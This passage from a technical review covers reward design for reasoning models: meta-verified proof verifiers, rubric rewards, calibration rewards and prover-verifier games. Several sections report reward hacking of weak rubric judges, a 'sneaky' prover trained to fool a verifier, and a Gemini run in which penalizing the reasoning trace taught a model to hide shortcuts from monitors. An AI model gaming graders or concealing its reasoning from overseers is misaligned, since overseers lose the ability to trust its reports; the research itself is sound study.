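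verifier's reward = format × (1 − |its score − experts' score|)

The format score is 1 if the analysis has the required parts and 0 if it doesn't. A verifier that gives 0.5 to a proof the experts scored 0 gets a reward of 0.5.

The verifier can earn this reward in full even when it invents the flaw behind a correct score. For example, it might give 0 to a proof with a fatal gap in its third step because of an imaginary mistake in the first. Shao and colleagues addressed this with meta-verification, in which a second model, trained on analyses graded by experts, reads the verifier's analysis and grades whether the flaws exist and justify the score. They multiply the verifier's reward by this grade, which ranges from 0 to 1, so a correct score based on an imaginary mistake can earn nothing.

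Rationale consistency, the measure in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, penalizes a judge for missing points that people made. Meta-verification mainly penalizes a judge for making up points, so a verifier that reports one real fatal flaw and overlooks another could still get full marks from it.

With meta-verification, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed just as accurate. The meta-verifier produced both quality figures and the training reward, so part of the rise may come from the verifier learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly.

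### A reward for admitting flaws

The researchers next trained a generator to write proofs, using the verifier's score as the reward. When they asked the generator to write a proof and mark it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore made it end each proof with an analysis of its own work, and rewarded both parts:

generator's reward = format × (0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment)

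self-assessment = (1 − |its own score − verifier's score|) × meta-verification grade

The table shows what this pays, assuming that an honest self-analysis gets a meta-verification grade of 1.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's score for itself | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 at most |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model always gets a higher reward for admitting a flaw in its proof than for denying it. The weights also ensure that a worse proof with an honest self-analysis never scores higher than a better proof. A fully correct proof with a worthless self-analysis scores 0.76, while a proof with minor errors and an honest self-analysis scores 0.62. The model therefore gets the highest reward by finding and fixing the flaws before it finishes.

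However, the formula assumes the verifier's score is correct. If the generator and the verifier miss the same gap, the reward is still 1. They are likely to miss the same gaps because each round of training starts the generator as a copy of the verifier.

As the proofs improved, their flaws became harder to find in one reading, and the verifier needed new labels. The researchers had the verifier analyze each proof many times, then used several meta-verification passes to check every analysis that reported a flaw. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score passed this check, the proof received that score. If no analysis contained a confirmed flaw, the proof received a 1. The researchers discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure completely replaced human labeling.

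For the hardest problems, the final model wrote 64 proofs and analyzed each one 64 times. In each round, it selected the 64 best proofs and rewrote each in response to eight of its analyses. It stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks, or after 16 rounds. Human experts marked the final proofs. The model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal in each. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, where the best human score was 90. On problems it didn't fully solve, it usually identified the real flaws in its own proof.

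The expert marks are much stronger evidence than the paper's comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 in-house problems, where DeepSeek's own verifier did the scoring. But the marks are for the whole system, run with a great deal of computation, so they don't show how much meta-verification contributed.

### What meta-verification adds

In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar reward in isolation. They trained a 35-billion-parameter verifier on about 2,000 expert annotations of university-level proofs. Their meta-verifier's task is easier than DeepSeek's, because it compares the verifier's analysis with an expert's account of where the proof goes wrong. The table shows results on 94 proofs held out from training. Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two columns.

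| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
| Rewarded for the verdict only | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 |
| Rewarded for verdict and reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |
| With extra difficult proofs and repaired proofs | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1 |
| Accepting only if eight separate readings agree | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1 |

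Rewarding the reasons accounted for only 2.6 of the 20.6 points gained, and there were so few proofs that the number of flawed ones rejected differed by fewer than five. Better training data helped most. Many of the difficult proofs were flawed, and training on them alone made the verifier reject too many proofs. The researchers therefore had models repair flawed proofs using the experts' corrections, and added the repaired versions as valid examples.

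Kong and colleagues also asked general-purpose models to grade 888 proofs. In the last column, a rejection counts only to the extent that the model's explanation matches the expert's.

| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected for the right reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
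| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

Claude Opus 4.8 accepted most of the flawed proofs. GPT-5.5 was stricter but also rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them for conventional omissions or harmless choices of notation. The researchers selected proofs on which a verifier gave conflicting verdicts, so these models would do better on ordinary proofs, and newer models may do better even on the selected ones. Still, a policy trained with such a judge would receive full reward for many flawed proofs.

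Models that wrote better proofs tended to be better at rejecting flawed ones, with a correlation of 0.78 across eleven models. But they can still miss errors that they rarely make themselves. Faulty reasoning or structure accounted for only 28 of GPT-5.5's 94 failed proofs, but for 88% of the flawed proofs it accepted.

Other work on verifiers for proofs in ordinary language includes *ProofVerifier* (2026) and *LeanPRM* (2026). *LeanPRM* bases its supervision on Lean, which could be more reliable than another model's judgment.

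### How a rubric becomes a reward

A medical question has no proof to verify, and two good answers may share few sentences. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave each question its own rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. A language model wrote the criteria from a reference answer and marked each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. A judge model then decides whether a response meets each criterion, and the reward is the share of the total weight it earns:

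reward = sum of weights of the criteria met / sum of all weights

The weights were 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. Suppose someone asks how to stop a nosebleed, and the rubric has one criterion of each kind.

| Criterion | Kind | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Says to pinch the soft part of the nose | Essential | 1.0 |
| Says to keep pressing for at least ten minutes | Important | 0.7 |
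| Mentions a cold compress | Optional | 0.3 |
| Avoids advising the person to tilt their head back | Pitfall | 0.9 |

A response that meets the first three criteria but also recommends tilting the head back earns 2.0 / 2.9 = 0.69. One that avoids the bad advice but doesn't mention pinching earns 1.9 / 2.9 = 0.66. An empty response earns 0.31 for not giving bad advice. An answer check is a rubric whose only criterion is that the answer is right.

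Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one rating from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than the weighted sum, though it makes the reward harder to interpret because the judge decides how much each criterion counts.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with each kind of reward. The policy trained with the best rubric-based reward scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond than the one trained with a 1–10 rating given without a rubric. These are relative gains, not percentage points. HealthBench is a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, and GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice science test. A smaller experiment on HealthBench separates the effect of the rubric from the effect of the reference answer.

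| What the judge had when giving its 1–10 rating | Policy's score |
|---|---|
| Only the question and response | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

Using either a reference answer or a rubric raised the score by about 8 points, and using a rubric based on a reference answer raised it by 12. Model-written rubrics did as well as human-written ones only when the model had a good answer to work from. A fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and containing correct information, did worse than rubrics written for each question.

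Rubrics can also supplement an answer check. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites work that used answer checks for closed questions and rubrics for open ones, and found that using both worked better than either reward alone. For mathematics, it points to rubrics that penalize unsound steps, which is how Mang and colleagues addressed miracle steps.

### Satisfying the judge without meeting the criteria

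Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much of an increase in rubric score reflects real improvement. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and separately with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models later graded the same responses against the same rubrics. At regular intervals, the researchers calculated what share of the criteria newly credited by the training judge all three panel models rejected.

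| | Weak judge | Stronger judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | From 39% to 65% | Between 15% and 21% |
| Science questions | From 63% to 75% | Between 19% and 28% |

With the weak judge, the share of newly earned credit that was false rose during training to more than half, but it showed no upward trend with the stronger judge. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge in the same way. Gunjal and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini as their judge, although their best method asked it for one rating instead of a verdict on each criterion.

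The mistakes fell into three groups of roughly equal size. Sometimes the criterion had several parts and the judge gave credit when the response met only one, such as giving a diagnosis without the required explanation. Sometimes the judge inferred a point that the response never made. In the remaining cases, it accepted a statement that was on the same general topic as the criterion but didn't meet it. The strong judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, in nearly the same proportions, so better judges seem to reduce all three kinds by similar amounts.

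A panel of leading models is expensive to run, so the researchers looked for a warning sign that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions, sampled responses, and measured how much the policy's probability of producing them fell when the rubric was removed. This drop shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it in the instructions. In each run, the measure correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak judge, it stopped improving around when the panel's scores peaked, while the training reward kept rising.

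Comparing two judges requires care, since the second may have its own biases. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) looks for scores that drift apart during training, because a fixed bias in either judge would only shift its scores by a constant amount. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in the judge, which let them see when a policy began to exploit each one.

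### Meeting the criteria without answering well

A policy can also actually meet every criterion and still get worse. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of models compare responses from the medical policy trained with the stronger judge against those from the untrained policy. The models chose the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but chose the untrained policy on 78.4% when they didn't. They also rated separate qualities on a seven-point scale.

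| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The likely cause is what the rubrics rewarded. About 90% of their weight was on things a response should contain, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, and only 9% was on checking that claims were true or that something was absent. It is easier to list what an answer should contain than all the ways it could be wrong, bloated or off the point. During training, the share of "contains" criteria that the responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the other kind fell slightly. The responses also became much longer and made more false claims.

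This evidence is correlational, each configuration had only one training run, and the panel consists of models with their own preferences. But the result casts some doubt on gains measured with rubrics. The policy trained with the stronger judge kept improving on HealthBench to the end of training, even though judges without a rubric again preferred the untrained policy's responses there.

One remedy, *RubricArmor* (2026), repairs faults in a rubric before training starts. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises and reweights the criteria during training in response to the policy's errors, while preserving the original rubric's intent. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random subset of the criteria at every training step. This should make it harder for the policy to exploit how the judge reads any one criterion, but it can't add a penalty that the rubric never contained.

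### Moral dilemmas

Rubrics are particularly useful for questions where people can defend opposite conclusions. *MoReBench* (2025) contains 1,000 moral dilemmas in which either a person asks for advice or an AI system has to act. In one, a friend has cooked an unappealing meal to show they care, and the user asks whether to force themselves to eat it. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria, at least 20 for each dilemma. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important), and a second expert reviewed every rubric.

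The criteria cover whether the reasoning identifies the relevant considerations, proceeds clearly, explains how they weigh against one another, gives useful guidance and avoids harmful advice. To test whether the rubrics favor one side, the researchers asked experts to write strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 dilemmas. The two sets had average scores of 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that chance could easily produce.

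GPT-OSS-120B then graded the reasoning traces of 14 models on half of the dilemmas. On average the traces met 81.1% of the criteria about harm but only 47.9% of those about weighing considerations. (The paper's text gives 41.5% for the second figure, which doesn't match its results for each model.) In a dilemma about AI chess tutors, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't connect students' reliance on the tutor with worse results in their next tournament.

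Models' scores showed little correlation with their results on tests of mathematics, coding and general reasoning, or with user preference on Chatbot Arena (all correlations were between −0.25 and 0.22). But with 14 models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.53 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a moderate relationship.

The traces are also not fully comparable. Developers of closed models mostly release summaries of the reasoning, which may omit points that would have earned credit. Smaller models often outscored larger ones in the same family, possibly because they wrote out more of their thinking. When the researchers adjusted for length, the largest model came first in four of the five families where a smaller model had outscored it.

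*MoReBench* is designed as a test rather than a reward. Developers who trained on it would probably meet the problem that Mahmoud and colleagues found, because fewer than 10% of its criteria have negative weights. A policy could raise its score by mentioning every consideration a philosopher might list, without weighing them any better.

### One score for each quality

Writing a rubric for every question takes a lot of work, so another approach is to score the same few qualities for all questions. Pan and colleagues describe two reward models that do this, ArmoRM and SRM. They rate qualities such as factual accuracy and style separately so that developers can see why a response scored well.

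The Dimension-level Reward Model applies the idea to reasoning traces. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *From &lt;Answer&gt; to &lt;Think&gt;*, combine three scores, after putting each on a common scale across the responses to one question:

reward = 0.1 × confidence + 0.2 × relevance + 0.7 × coherence

Confidence is the average log-probability the policy assigned to the tokens in its trace plus the total log-probability it assigned to the answer. Relevance measures how well the trace fits the question, any documents supplied and the final answer. Coherence is the score that an existing 70-billion-parameter reward model gives the trace as a piece of text.

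To train with this reward, the researchers sampled 20 responses to each question in *RewardBench 2* and trained the policy to prefer the highest-scoring response over the lowest-scoring one. For comparison, they trained another copy to prefer a random response with the right answer over a random one with a wrong answer. The table shows accuracy for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Benchmark | Before training | Trained on answers | Trained on the three scores |
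|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (Math500) | 39.6% | 43.4% | 48.4% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 31.3% | 32.8% | 35.9% |
| Predicting what code does (CRUXEval) | 50.4% | 52.6% | 57.5% |
| Questions that combine several documents (2Wiki) | 31.2% | 35.8% | 39.9% |

The gains are broad, but the comparison probably favors the three scores, because pairing the best response with the worst gives a clearer contrast than pairing two at random. In separate reinforcement learning experiments, the scores alone sometimes did worse than an answer check. On Math500, the same Llama model reached 40.8% with the answer check, 38.0% with the three scores and 45.4% with both. The scoring models were also given the correct answer in those experiments, so the reward still depended on an answer key.

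### What the three scores measure

Confidence doesn't depend on whether the policy is right, although Wang and colleagues describe it as a measure of "uncertainty calibration". A wrong answer that the policy gives a probability of 0.99 has a log-probability of −0.01, so it scores higher than a right answer given 0.60, which has a log-probability of −0.51. This reward would therefore push even a calibrated policy to be more decisive. Choosing responses to *RewardBench 2* questions by confidence alone gave slightly lower accuracy than choosing at random, for all three models tested.

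Coherence has most of the weight, and its score comes from a reward model that scores whole responses, the kind of model whose limits motivated the project. The paper warns that such models may reward correct answers with flawed reasoning. It also notes that they usually learn from preference data, so the coherence score may favor long or polished responses. When the researchers used the scores to choose among an untrained Llama model's responses, choosing by coherence alone gave a right answer 78.55% of the time, and choosing by the weighted mixture gave one 78.57% of the time.

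The other two scores mattered more in training. The Llama model trained on the mixture beat the one trained on coherence alone on 17 of 19 benchmarks. But the best weights are uncertain. On a second dataset, the best weights for choosing Qwen3-8B's responses were 0.7 for confidence, 0.3 for relevance and zero for coherence, although the gain over the standard weights was tiny.

Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o look for flawed reasoning behind right answers, and it found much less in the training examples that the three scores had selected. They didn't report the same check on the trained policies' outputs. Their example shows that a more coherent trace doesn't always give better reasons. A user asks for a private person's home address. One response refuses and the other supplies an address. A randomly chosen trace wavers between the two but mentions privacy before settling on the refusal.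 The trace with the highest score is more consistent, but its main argument is that the address is probably made up.

### Who writes the criteria and who applies them

All of these methods require someone to decide what counts as good reasoning and a model to recognize it. In mathematics, deciding is relatively easy because experts largely agree on what makes a proof valid. A supposed flaw in a proof also either exists or doesn't, so a second model can check the flaws the first one reports. Even so, Kong and colleagues needed thousands of examples and eight readings of every proof to mark proofs reliably.

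Writing rubrics and meta-verification are both harder outside mathematics. Gunjal and colleagues' results suggest that a model needs a good answer to write a good rubric, and the questions that most need a rubric may not have such an answer. Meta-verification would also be less decisive for a moral dilemma. A second model could confirm that a trace never mentions the friend's feelings, but it would be harder to confirm that the trace gave them too little weight.

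Applying the criteria is also uncertain. The judge in *MoReBench* scored 76.3 for agreement with human experts, measured as the lowest F1 across several categories, and the best alternative scored 77.5. The members of Mahmoud and colleagues' panel scored 79 to 81 on a similar measure, which is about how well human graders agree with one another. A stronger judge can't improve much on that level of agreement while people disagree about whether a response meets a criterion.

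The result is a gap between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. Developers can often detect a policy exploiting an answer check by reading its solution or testing it on new problems, but they usually test for rubric exploitation with another rubric, which may reward the same padding. The gap is visible even within mathematics, where Kong and colleagues found that leading models did much worse on advanced proofs than on a contest that checks only final answers. GPT-5.5 scored 64.5 on undergraduate proofs and 48.9 on proofs at the level of doctoral qualifying exams.

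## Rewarding calibration and readability, and the risk of grading written reasoning

Calibration is easier to reward than most of the qualities an answer check misses, because comparing a model's stated confidence with how often it is right requires only an answer key. Judging whether an argument is valid requires an expert or a strong model. Readability is harder to reward than calibration because the grader has to judge the text itself. If that text is the reasoning trace, the policy may learn to write a different trace without changing its behavior.

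### Why guessing pays

For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a DeepSeek model three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

They compare the model to a student taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student with a 10% chance of guessing right can expect 0.1 points from a guess and 0 from "I don't know", so admitting ignorance never improves the expected score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit, but may still rank an admission of ignorance below a fair response that contains invented facts. Answer checks in training also score answers as 1 or 0, so they encourage guessing too.

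Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold, t, in their instructions. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would cost t / (1 − t) points. For a test taker whose chance of being right is p:

expected score for answering = p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

Answering earns a positive score on average only when p, the chance of being right, is greater than the threshold t. With a threshold of 75%, a correct answer earns 1 point and a mistake loses 3. (The paper gives 2, which doesn't match its formula.) Answering with a 60% chance of being right then loses 0.6 points on average, while answering with a 90% chance gains 0.6. The paper recommends that established benchmarks adopt this rule, because adding a separate test for invented facts wouldn't stop them from rewarding guesses.

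The exam comparison explains why models answer when they should abstain, but not why they sound so sure. An answer check gives a right answer a reward of 1 whether the response calls it certain or a guess. Yet in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that training an 8-billion-parameter model on answer checks raised its average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and worsened its overconfidence on competition problems. (This is a different team from the Ma and colleagues who tested reward models on equations without words.) Ma, Wen and colleagues point out that a policy can maximize this reward by putting all its probability on a single right response, so nothing in the reward keeps the policy uncertain.

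The starting model also affects calibration. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found that answer-based reinforcement learning improved accuracy more than supervised fine-tuning did, but left models overconfident. Fine-tuning calibrated them much better. Before this training, the models already gave high probability to whatever decision they reached, so reinforcement learning had few well-calibrated responses to reinforce.

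### Reward models that prefer confidence

Preference training adds to the problem. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), Leng, Huang and colleagues took pairs of responses from a reward model benchmark and added a line to each response stating a random confidence level, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3) on a scale from 0 to 10. When two responses were identical except for this line, the reward models consistently preferred the one stating higher confidence, even if the response was bad. When the better response stated low confidence and the worse one stated high confidence, the models chose the worse response much more often than they did without the added lines.

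Reward models' training data rarely includes explicit confidence scores, so this preference may come from a broader preference for assertive text, which crowdworkers share. Policies trained against reward models learn it too. On a set of common-sense questions, models gave a wide range of confidence scores before preference training and mostly top scores after it.

Leng and colleagues tried two remedies. One is to fine-tune the reward model on copies of the same response with different scores, so that it prefers high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. On grade-school mathematics, this reduced calibration error by 6.44 points compared with standard preference training, and accuracy rose by 2.73 points. The other remedy leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score, r, after removing the confidence line from the response:

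adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − running average of r) × (confidence − 0.5)

If the running average is 1.0, a response that scores 1.5 earns 1.9 when it states 90% confidence and 1.1 when it states 10%. A response that scores 0.5 earns 0.1 at 90% confidence and 0.9 at 10%. The adjustment favors confidence in good responses, but it doesn't reward accurate confidence levels. Because the adjustment is linear in the stated confidence, a policy whose expected score is even slightly above average earns the most by stating 100%.

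### A reward for accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use a reward that doesn't have this flaw. The policy writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of how uncertain the answer is, and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, which people have long used to grade weather forecasts. The table shows the rewards for an answer that has a 60% chance of being right.

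| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 80% | 0.96 | −0.64 | 0.32 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

The plain answer reward averages 0.60 in every row. For an answer with chance p of being right and stated confidence q, the new reward averages p² − (q − p)², so the best confidence to state is always p. Stating p gives an average of p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. The new reward therefore gives the policy no incentive to sacrifice accuracy for better calibration.

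The Brier score alone would not guarantee this, because a policy could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. The guarantee would also fail if a logarithmic penalty replaced the squared one. An answer with a 60% chance of being right would then get an average reward of −0.07 even if its confidence were accurate, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would get 0. Giving more weight to correctness would only move the problem to answers with a lower chance of being right. Damani and colleagues show that a similar guarantee is possible with any bounded penalty that is lowest, on average, when the stated confidence is accurate.

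Their reward is closely related to the proposal of Kalai and colleagues. Suppose a test uses every threshold t from 0 to 1 equally often and counts the policy as answering whenever its stated confidence exceeds t. A right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t, which is the proposed rule on a different scale. The reward above is then exactly twice the average score. This trains the policy for all thresholds at once, so a hospital and a quiz app could choose different ones afterwards.

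### How well it works

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. In two thirds of the examples, they had removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs. They tested the model on similar questions and on six other sets. To measure calibration error, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

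| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on other sets | Calibration error on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Answer reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Answer reward, with a second model estimating confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Answer and calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The answer-trained model had a calibration error of 0.37, the same as a model that always claimed 100% confidence and was right 63% of the time. The answer-trained model's confidence also didn't separate right answers from wrong ones at all. The calibration reward corrected this but lowered accuracy by 0.9 points.

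A model that always stated 62% confidence would have a calibration error near zero without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, so the drop to 0.03 is less impressive than it looks. That model's average squared error would be about 0.24, compared with 0.21 for the trained model. The trained model gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. So it learned its overall success rate very well and the difficulty of each question moderately well.

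On mathematics, the calibration reward reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy (72.7% against 72.9%). A separate model matched it on calibration error and distinguished right answers from wrong ones better. Training first on 500 examples of written uncertainty analysis removed that difference, but accuracy on unrelated tasks fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the written analysis of uncertainty. Asking the answer-trained model for the same analysis reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. Without the analysis, the calibration-trained model's error rose from 0.03 to 0.09, and its responses were less than half as long.

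Calibration also helped when the model answered a question several times, because weighting each vote by its stated confidence gave better accuracy than a plain majority vote. But on unfamiliar tasks the error of 0.21 is still large, and the model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%.

### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

Ma and colleagues found that the combined reward lowered accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems. This doesn't contradict the proof by Damani and colleagues, which concerns the best possible policy rather than how training reaches it. Ma and colleagues prove that the updates for accuracy and calibration conflict when a policy is overconfident and its right responses tend to be its more confident ones. Making those responses more likely raises the policy's average confidence, while calibration requires lowering it. The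 conflict may be weaker than the proof suggests, though, because their calculation treats accuracy as fixed, and higher accuracy also narrows the gap between an overconfident model's confidence and its accuracy.

Their solution, DCPO, rewards the reasoning and answer tokens only for correctness, and the tokens that state the confidence only for calibration. The confidence target combines whether the response was right with how many responses in its group were right, which makes it less noisy than a single result. Across five mathematics benchmarks, accuracy matched that of answer-only training and was 4.3% higher than with the combined reward. Calibration error fell from 0.435 before training to 0.128.

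DCPO penalizes the absolute gap between confidence and target, which can reward overconfidence. Suppose 60% of a group's responses are right, the policy can't tell which, and the two parts of the target have equal weight. The target is then 0.8 for a right response and 0.3 for a wrong one. Stating 80% confidence gives an average gap of 0.20, smaller than the 0.24 from stating 60%. Penalizing the squared gap instead would make 60% the best choice.

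A later method by Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, does square it. (They are not the team behind DM-PRM.) They also argue that models shouldn't write their confidence as a number. They found that even after calibration training, models use only a handful of numbers, and right and wrong answers often share the same one. Randomness in the number also adds error. A model that should say 60%, but says 50% half the time and 70% the other half, adds 0.01 to its average squared error.

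Their method, CREDO, reserves two tokens and reads the confidence from the model's probabilities for them:

confidence = P(high token) / (P(high token) + P(low token))

If the probabilities are 0.006 and 0.004, the confidence is 0.6. Since this number is calculated instead of sampled, training can adjust it directly and doesn't depend on good numbers appearing by chance. CREDO also gives extra weight to responses with surprising results, such as a confident mistake. It had the best accuracy and calibration of the methods Fan and colleagues compared on mathematics and code. The drawback is that the software around the model has to extract the confidence and show it to the user.

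*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) starts with a low weight on calibration and raises it as right answers become more common. A calibration reward alone doesn't encourage a policy to replace a wrong answer with a right one, so accuracy can stagnate while confidence becomes more informative.

These methods all check confidence against the final answer. A policy that is sure the answer is 32 eggs earns the full calibration reward if 32 is right, even if its arithmetic contains two errors that cancel. *RL-ARC* (2026) asks the model to state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. Whether well-calibrated confidence indicates a sound trace is a separate empirical question.

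### Solutions that a weaker reader can check

Training a model only to get right answers can make its solutions harder for people to check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found this effect with grade-school mathematics and developed a way to partly reverse it.

In a prover-verifier game, a large model, the prover, is trained to write solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, is trained to predict whether each solution is correct. A "helpful" prover is rewarded when the verifier accepts its correct solutions, and a "sneaky" prover when the verifier accepts its incorrect ones. The verifier then trains on the new solutions, including the incorrect ones it accepted, and the cycle repeats.

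The verifier is small because a strong one could work out the answer itself and accept a solution that contains only "32", while a weak one needs the steps, such as "3 × 12 = 36, and 36 − 4 = 32". The sneaky prover is included because a verifier has weaknesses that a helpful prover could exploit to get its solutions accepted without explaining its work. Training the verifier on the sneaky solutions removes some of these weaknesses.

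During training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time also became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, though they had played no part in the training. However, the helpful prover remained less accurate than a model trained for correctness alone.

People became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. Training a model to convince a reader can therefore make wrong solutions more convincing as well as making right ones clearer, and telling these effects apart requires knowing which solutions are correct. In mathematics, solutions can be checked against an answer key, although this would again count a solution as correct if its errors canceled out. On questions without a key, a prover rewarded for persuading the verifier might become helpful or sneaky, and we couldn't tell which from the reward.

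Yu and colleagues' reward for sufficiency also depends on a reader, which is another model. By late 2026, models often read traces to look for signs of misbehavior. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes developers as typically having one advanced AI agent review another's actions and reasoning text. A trace the monitor can't follow is of little use for this, but one the policy has learned to write for the monitor's approval may be worse, because it looks informative.

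### Changing the writing but not the behavior

A policy sometimes finds a shortcut, a way to pass the automatic check without properly doing the task. Penalizing traces that openly discuss the shortcut seems an obvious remedy. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds 40% of the time, the shortcut always passes the check, and the penalty for discussing it is 0.8.

| What the policy does | Average reward from the check | Penalty on the trace | Total |
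|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Shortcut, discussed in the trace | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Shortcut, not discussed | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With the penalty, an honest attempt gets more reward than a shortcut mentioned in the trace, but an unmentioned shortcut still gets the most. The policy can learn to leave the shortcut out of its traces without planning to deceive, because some traces happen not to mention it and training makes those more likely.

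Google saw this effect in a small training run that was not part of any production model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details. During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

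The 61% drop is in how often certain terms appeared, and open discussion of shortcuts may have declined much less. In an example with 100 shortcuts at the start, 89 are mentioned and 11 are not. If the 26% increase applies to the shortcuts themselves, there are 126 at the end, with 80 mentioned and 46 not. Mentioned shortcuts fall by only about 10%, while unmentioned ones roughly quadruple. Someone tracking only the wording would have seen a large improvement while the model's behavior was getting worse.

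In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that grading the trace caused the decline, rather than training in general. The evidence is still limited to small runs. The 36.4% may also be too low, since a shortcut that the trace doesn't mention is harder to find.

Larger models may be better at adjusting what they write. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a series of forum posts, quotes Google's figures and reports that the earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro can control its chain of thought better than any current model. No one knew this when the model came out because the benchmark that measures this ability didn't exist yet.

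### Why faithfulness is hard to reward

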